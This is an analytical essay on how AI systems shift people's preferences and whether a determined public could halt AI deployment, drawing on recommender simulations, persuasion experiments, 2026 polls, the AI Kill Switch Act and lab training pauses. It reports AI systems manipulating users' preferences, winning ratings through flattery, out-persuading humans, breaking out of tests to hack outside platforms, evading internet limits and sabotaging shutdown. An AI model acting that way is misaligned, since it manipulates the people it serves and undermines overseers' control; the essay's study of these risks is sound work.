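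Imagining that the fox wants the grapes is enough to show that he has no influence over whether he gets them, but it doesn't show whether his change of mind was bad. Elster contrasts the fox, whose wishes change through a process he isn't aware of, with people who deliberately train themselves to want what they can have, as Stoics and Buddhists do. A poll would record both as content. Evidence of adaptation is hard to collect because people who have fully adapted report no unmet wishes, so a researcher needs to know what they wanted beforehand.

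### AI systems that change what people want

Recommender systems choose which videos, posts or products to show people, and companies often train them to maximise engagement, such as clicks. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out that some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. A system trained to maximise engagement over a long period may therefore get more of it by changing its users' preferences than by serving the ones they have.

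They tested this on simulated users, whose preferences researchers can measure exactly, unlike those of real people. One recommender maximised engagement at the next step only, and another over the long run. A third also pursued long-run engagement, but its training gave equal weight to how well its choices suited two other sets of preferences: those the users started with, and those they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. The second set is a rough substitute for having no recommender. The table gives the total value of the recommendations to users under each set of preferences.

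| Preferences used as the judge | Next step only | Long run | Long run, with the added terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Users' initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender is the best of the three when judged by users' current preferences, but useless or worse when judged by either of the other two sets of preferences. It would therefore come out ahead in a survey of user satisfaction. The added terms reduce value by about 30%, measured by current preferences. However, Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a simulation in which changing people's preferences was rewarded, and they note that nobody had yet measured how much real recommenders change preferences.

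AI systems other than recommenders can also have an incentive to change users' preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an imaginary user, Bob, who objects to conspiracy theories. Showing him one scores −100 but turns him into a believer, and each one after that scores +100. An AI trained to maximise Bob's satisfaction at each moment will convert him if it plans three or more steps ahead. Before his conversion, Bob would want the AI never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he became a believer. Afterwards, he would want it always to show them, even if he stopped believing, so no behaviour is best by both standards.

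Planning fewer steps ahead would protect Bob, but it doesn't always help. Clickbait raises engagement immediately and loses users' trust only later, so a system that plans only a few steps ahead has a stronger incentive to use it. Carroll and colleagues also warn about training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, because an answer can get a high rating by winning the rater over, such as through flattery.

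The best evidence that AI can change real people's preferences comes from experiments on persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In three of their four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a chat. They were randomly assigned to chat with an AI or a human who argued for the proposal, without being told which, or to a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes.

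In the first two experiments, AI raised agreement by 13.9 points more than the control chat did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, managed 8.3 points after choosing the issues and preparing for about eight hours. Professional canvassers managed 6.9 and ordinary members of the public 4.7. The debaters didn't improve significantly after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them.

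The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims persuaded people more, and the total number of claims predicted the effect better than the number of accurate claims did.

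In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence over the control group, and canvassers from a fundraising firm raised it by 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 people from the first three experiments again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The fourth experiment's effect on giving was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. The researchers hadn't preregistered this follow-up, but its results fit the idea that one conversation rarely changes anyone's mind permanently. Nobody knows whether the effects of daily conversations would accumulate.

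A temporary effect can still settle a vote. Suppose that 600 of the 1,001 voters have come to want B, and on the morning of the vote a campaigner for A has an AI talk to each of them. A needs to win over only 100, or one in six. In the experiments, 48% of the people who opposed a proposal supported it after talking to an AI. At that rate, A would gain 288 votes and win by 689 to 312. The rate may be too high for other issues, since the debaters had picked the ones they thought easiest to argue. Some people might also have changed their answers anyway. But A would win with just over a third of that rate. If the vote came ten months after the conversations, most of the effect would probably have worn off and B would win.

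### Which preferences should the researcher use?

The simplest remedy is to assume that the new preferences stay fixed. In the two-equation model, x stays at 1 whatever people get, and the outcome climbs towards 1, as in the first row of the earlier table. This separates the effect of the outcome rule from changes in opinion. But it assumes that the system people live under does not affect what they want. If residents' demand for trams never lasts more than five years, it is little use to them that the city would build trams after thirty years of steady demand.

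The researcher can instead release the preferences after the change and let them respond, which gives 0.2, a figure nearer to what people would experience. The outcome's movement must be divided by the original change of 1, not by the 0.2 of it that survives. But c does not distinguish between the reasons people's preferences change. Some residents may stop wanting trams because they learn that buses are faster, and then the city has done nothing wrong by not building a line. Reporting both numbers helps, because the difference between 1 and 0.2 is the part of people's influence that depends on why the original change does not last.

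A third remedy is to go back to earlier preferences. The researcher asks whether the city would build trams if residents again wanted what they wanted in the first year. Carroll and colleagues discuss the same idea in their 2024 paper as an objective for AI systems and find problems with it. A therapy chatbot that served a patient's initial preferences could encourage the unhealthy habits of thought he already had. They also adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. If an AI helps him become one, he will hate the life, but an AI that served his original wishes should still keep him a poet.

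One could also use the preferences people would have had without the system, as the added terms in the recommender experiment do. That requires a good forecast of those preferences. When Carroll and colleagues replaced users' true preferences with estimates from a model trained on their past choices, the long-run recommender's score by this standard rose from −1.09 to 2.05. It still ranked well below the recommender with the added terms. For a government or an economy, it is hard even to define what having no system would mean.

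These objections matter more for building an AI than for measuring influence. An AI that serves people's earlier preferences has to treat them as the right ones, but a researcher only needs them to be preferences that people could have. For measurement, it therefore doesn't matter if the first-year residents were wrong about trams.

The last remedy is to use what people would want after reflection. Carroll and colleagues cite coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 and which means roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more carefully. This would deal with the fox, who would presumably admit on reflection that he likes grapes. But nobody can observe reflective preferences, so somebody has to decide what information people would have and how much they would think. A researcher who thinks trams are a good idea could easily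 conclude that a reflective public would want them. If people reflect by talking to an AI, their reflective preferences are also subject to the influence the remedy was meant to remove.

Carroll and colleagues suggest a cautious rule for AI systems that avoids choosing among a person's preferences. Under this rule, an AI should act only in ways that all the person's possible selves would find at least as good as the AI doing nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing satisfies the rule.

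### Influence over the preferences themselves

All these remedies trace influence from people's preferences to the outcome, so they leave out whoever shaped those preferences. In the vote that the campaigner won for A, the voters got what they wanted on the day, and they would have got B if they had still wanted it. Any measure that starts from their preferences on the day therefore gives them full influence. Kulveit and colleagues define alignment as the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, and a system could meet that definition by changing what they want. But their argument about disempowerment doesn't depend on satisfaction alone, because they also worry that companies will use growing economic power to shape public opinion.

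A researcher can detect this kind of influence by applying the same test to the campaigner. If the campaigner had wanted B, there would have been no conversations and B would have won by 600 to 401. The campaigner therefore has influence over the policy through the voters' preferences, much as Scalia had influence through Thomas's vote when Thomas followed him. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the companies that build the most persuasive systems could have this kind of influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if every campaign could use those systems.

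Researchers can estimate how far an AI moves people's opinions by choosing at random who talks to it. This gets harder as more people use the AI. If nearly everyone used the same AI every day, researchers could still ask some people to stop for a month, but those people would already have been influenced by it for years and would live among others who were still using it.

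## Could society halt or reverse AI deployment if people wanted it?

Suppose that 80% of Americans came to want companies to stop releasing more powerful AI systems and to withdraw most of those already in use. Suppose also that this view was shared across parties, regions and income groups and lasted twenty years. Most of the reasons a responsive society might not react to a small or brief counterfactual preference change would not apply to one this large, widely shared and lasting. If AI use continued anyway, people would have very little influence over one of the most consequential things their society does.

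The 80% can get their way only if their wish for a halt leads to action through laws, customers, staff or companies. The halt also has to come before AI is too hard to remove, and rival countries must not make it pointless. The attempt can fail on any of these conditions, and the evidence for each is different.

### Influence that comes from being needed

The main reason to expect an attempt to halt or reverse AI deployment to fail comes from Kulveit and colleagues. They think people steer their societies explicitly, through actions such as votes, strikes and boycotts, and implicitly, because economies and governments can't run without people. Workers have earned about 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending, which mostly depends on those earnings, makes up about 70% of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, as well as soldiers and police officers who might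 refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that implicit influence matters more than it appears to, since nobody has ever seen a society without it.

AI could remove people's ability to halt or reverse its deployment. Workers who go on strike have little leverage over a company that can use AI instead. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to please everyone else, much as some oil-rich states answer less to their citizens because they don't need to tax them. One loss can also lead to another. If the state replaces lost wages with payments to everyone, people come to rely for their income on a government that no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss could become "effectively irreversible", even if no AI system seizes power, because people would have lost the means of correcting it.

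History gives this argument some support, but people can also have influence without being needed. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments are often afraid to cut pensions because pensioners vote. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live among millions of workers, and that Norway still taxes and employs its people. No society has yet managed without most of its members' labour, so we can't check whether votes alone would be enough. We can ask whether the explicit channels would bring about a halt now, while people are still needed.

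### What people want at present

The 80% are hypothetical. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late September 2026 poll of 2,140 American adults by the AP-NORC Center, a survey research group, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said too fast. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. However, a poll from the same month, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), found that Americans wanted to slow AI's development but not stop it.

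Earlier polls also found broad support for caution about AI. In a poll in The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025), 77% said that businesses should get AI right even if that meant slower progress. In December 2025, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach, while two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. These questions asked people to choose between care and haste, which makes going slowly sound sensible, while the later one asked what they thought of the current speed, so the fall from about 80% to 64% doesn't mean that people have grown less worried.

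The size of the imagined change depends on the survey question. Only about 16 in every 100 people would have to change their answer for 80% to say AI is moving too fast, but most of the country would have to change theirs for 80% to say it should be stopped.

### Whether a halt is possible

The most powerful systems run on computers that their developers control, so the developers can withdraw them. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. The US government also has some power to restrict access. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'* cites a statement by members of Congress that the Commerce Department had used export controls to restrict access to two Anthropic models with advanced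 hacking abilities.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require developers to keep the ability to slow down or shut off their systems. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so after certain incidents, such as a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, or unintended behaviour causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

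The 80% couldn't use this law to get what they want, because public opposition is not one of the triggers. The department would have no grounds to act against AI systems that behaved as their developers intended, even if most people wanted them gone. The bill also covers only systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earn their operators at least $500 million a year. It may not cover the event that prompted it, in July, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that companies haven't offered to outsiders.

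Critics doubt that such a switch would work. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), the policy analyst Adam Thierer says the government is very unlikely to be able to use the bill immediately against a cyber intrusion. He also fears companies would do the legal minimum instead of competing on safety. These worries are reasonable for emergencies, when hours matter, but they are less relevant to a public that wants AI gone, because it could give companies a year to wind down their services.

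Copies that people have already downloaded are a bigger obstacle. A government can forbid businesses to use them, but ordering a developer to withdraw a model won't delete it from private computers. So ending all AI use is probably already impossible, or would take so much surveillance that many of the 80% would hate it. Stopping the development of more powerful systems and ending most commercial use of existing ones still looks feasible.

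### Whether anyone would act on the wish

Congress could pass a stronger law than the Kill Switch Act, but even that bill was still in committee in late November, four months after its introduction. President Trump opposes slowing AI down because he fears that China would gain an advantage, and Congress needs two thirds of both houses to override a veto. The leading companies instead signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September that calls for internal and external reviews but does not halt deployment.

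If 80% of Americans supported a halt, some politicians in both parties would probably champion it. Caughey and Warshaw found that American state politicians mostly adapt to opinion while in office, and national politicians have the same reason to. But if the president and enough senators kept opposing a halt, the public would have to wait for an election. Americans who came to want a halt in December 2026 couldn't elect a new president until November 2028, and the winner wouldn't take office until January 2029. A researcher who used a time horizon shorter than about two years could find no response even if voters would eventually get the halt they wanted.

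States might act sooner, but Congress could restrict them. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reports. One of its sponsors has since proposed keeping state laws that are more protective, but Broadband Breakfast found no bill text for that version.

Customers could stop buying AI, but individual buying decisions are a poor way to express a wish for society to stop using it. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (The Pulse of NH) describes an October poll in which 57% of Americans said AI was bad for society, yet 50% said it was good for them personally. Suppose using AI is worth £10 a month to each of 1,001 people, but their combined use does each of them £20 of harm a month. All of them would be better off if nobody used it, but anyone who gives it up alone loses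 £10 and reduces the harm to each person by about 2 pence. Everyone may therefore keep paying for AI even if everyone wants its use to end. Sales figures show what people choose while others keep using AI, so they are poor evidence about whether people want a halt.

Employees have more leverage because the companies still need them. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and more signed later. The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

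In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi, who supports the statement, stresses that its signatories are asking for mechanisms to use later, not for a slowdown now. People could therefore sign it while disagreeing about whether to use them. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers having a plan to panicking.

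The statement also says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If they are right, their researchers may be among the first to lose the influence that comes from being needed. A thousand researchers can stop a company that depends on them by threatening to resign, but they can't stop one whose AI does the research. Staff who would refuse to build something therefore have more power now than they may have in a few years.

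### Did public opinion cause the 2026 pauses?

Besides cancelling a release, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. In September, after an agent got around limits on its internet use, the company said it was pausing training in which its most capable models could use tools. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, reported in August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

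These pauses show that companies can stop, but they look like responses to security incidents. Most Americans already preferred caution in 2025, and the companies kept releasing more powerful models. By the summer of 2026, however, AI systems had started breaking into other people's computers, which would give a company good reasons to pause even if the public loved AI. The employees' statement appeared about a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*), and the Kill Switch Act came two days after the disclosure.

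Public opinion may still have contributed. Companies that expect hostile voters to demand strict laws have a reason to look careful, and the same incident might not have led to a pause in a country that was enthusiastic about AI. To separate the effect of public opinion from that of the breach, we would need to see a comparable breach where the public wasn't worried, or a sharp rise in worry without a breach. Neither has happened. We can therefore infer little from the pauses about what companies would do if 80% of the public wanted them to stop and nothing had gone wrong.

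### When stopping alone is costly

According to the employees' statement, every company and country faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI progress. In The Indian Express's *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms*, Shantanu Jain of OpenAI says that companies and countries each have an interest in going as fast as they can, even if humanity would be better off going slower. Kulveit and colleagues add that if some countries give up the benefits of AI to protect their people's influence, the strongest economies may be those where people have the least influence. They expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps unless countries coordinate.

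Whether the public looks powerful depends on whose preferences change. If only Americans want a halt and everyone else's wishes stay fixed, America has to stop alone. If people in rival countries also want one, their governments have less reason to take advantage of an American halt, although the governments still have to make an agreement and check that everyone keeps it.

Suppose 700 of the 1,001 people would vote for a halt if it cost nothing, and 10 of them change their minds for every 1% of national income it would cost. A halt costs 25% if the country stops alone, because foreign competitors take its business, and 5% if its rivals stop too. Both costs rise by 3 percentage points a year as people come to depend on AI. The table compares these 700 supporters with a unanimous public that is equally sensitive to cost.

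| Support for a halt that costs nothing | Last year a majority would vote to stop alone | Last year a majority would vote to stop together with rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 700 | Never | 4 |
| 1,001 | 8 | 15 |

With 700 supporters, the country would never stop alone, because only 450 people would accept the cost even at the start. With an agreement between countries, 650 would accept it, and a halt would remain possible for four years. Competition and dependence both reduce people's influence here, but a larger change in what people want can temporarily overcome either.

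People who vote against a costly national halt still get what they want from the options they have. But they have lost influence over which options are available, because they would prefer everyone to stop and no domestic vote can bring that about.

### How long earlier reversals took

Societies have abandoned technologies before. Germany's nuclear power stations are a good example because the country depended on them and public opposition was strong for decades, with polls mostly showing opposition after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. In 2000 a government of Social Democrats and Greens agreed with the power companies to phase out nuclear power, but in 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives.

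The Fukushima accident in Japan began on 11 March 2011. Within a week, Merkel's government had ordered Germany's seven oldest reactors to shut down, and in June the German parliament voted to close all 17 by the end of 2022. Eight never restarted, and the last three closed in April 2023, slightly late because of an energy crisis. The reversal took 12 years counting from the 2011 vote, or 37 counting from Chernobyl.

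It is hard to say whether public opinion or the Fukushima accident ended nuclear power in Germany. The accident didn't make German reactors any less safe, and many countries kept theirs. But it seems to have made a long-standing preference for closing the reactors urgent, at a time when Merkel's party faced important regional elections. So the preference probably mattered a great deal, though for years it was too weak to prevail without a shock. By the time the last reactors closed, most Germans told pollsters that closing them was a mistake, which shows that a slow response can satisfy a preference the public no longer holds.

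Germany could close its nuclear reactors alone, because France's reactors didn't make this harder and Germany could burn coal or import electricity instead. Abandoning CFCs, gases once common in spray cans and refrigerators, required countries to coordinate. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978. Countries signed a treaty, the Montreal Protocol, in 1987. Rich countries ended nearly all production by 1996, and developing countries did so by 2010.

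The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so a country couldn't profit much by refusing to join. It also helped that chemical companies could make substitutes. Human workers are perhaps the only substitute for AI that can do the same work at the same price, and their skills may fade while AI does their jobs. Hospitals, banks and governments would be sensible to check regularly whether they could still operate without AI.

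Both reversals took more than a decade after the decisive vote or treaty, and the reactors and refrigerators involved did not improve themselves during that time. If AI develops as fast as its developers expect, a twelve-year effort to remove it might become much harder by the third year.

### Could a determined public still stop it?

There is a strong case that a halt is still possible in the short run. The most advanced AI depends on large data centres, which are hard to hide, and on a few companies that answer to governments. Those companies have shown they can stop training and cancel releases. Kulveit and colleagues also believe it is currently possible to intervene, though they think nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

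The 80% would also need the means to change their arrangements with AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* identifies the permanent loss of those means as the existential danger. Americans still have those means to some degree, including the right to decide and alternatives to the systems they use.

People who think it is already too late to halt or reverse AI deployment point to competition and dependence. No government wants to fall behind its rivals, and each year more firms, schools and households build their routines around AI. Public support for a halt might not last either, since AI systems are very persuasive and the companies that own them would have a strong incentive to use them to argue against it.

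These facts show that a halt would be expensive and that most people haven't so far wanted it enough to pay for it, but not that it is impossible. The best guess is that if 80% of Americans wanted a halt now and kept wanting it, they could stop the release of more powerful systems in their own country within a few years. They would struggle to undo most existing use, and they couldn't stop the rest of the world without new international agreements. The estimate for ten years from now should be lower, by an amount that depends on how quickly AI replaces the people whose cooperation governments and companies need.

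### Why smaller rules don't answer the question

Governments are more likely to follow public opinion on modest AI rules, such as labels on AI-generated images or protection for whistleblowers, than on a halt. Suppose a government considers 100 proposals about AI, follows the majority on 90 of the 99 minor ones, and would refuse a halt even if most people wanted one. If most people did want a halt, this government would follow the public 90% of the time, and one that also granted the halt would do so 91% of the time. Averaging over many proposals hides whether a government would grant a halt, which is the question here.

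Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *REFRAMING AI LOSS OF CONTROL*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, including the ability to change those goals later. They note that control exists at different levels, so people can lose it over lesser matters and keep it over more important ones. The reverse is also possible, as when people can decide what label an AI system carries and which errors its owner must report, but not whether their society uses the system.

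Minor rules also cost companies little and rarely threaten a country's position against its rivals. A halt would meet resistance that a labelling rule does not, so a government's response to public opinion on labelling is a poor guide to its response on a halt. Studying minor rules can also make the public look less influential than it is. A government may ignore public opinion on a technical rule that few voters care about, and still give way when most of the country is determined to get something. In 2010 a researcher could have cited Merkel's extension of the reactors' lives as proof that German opinion on nuclear power didn't count, but about three months after the extension took effect, her government was switching reactors off.
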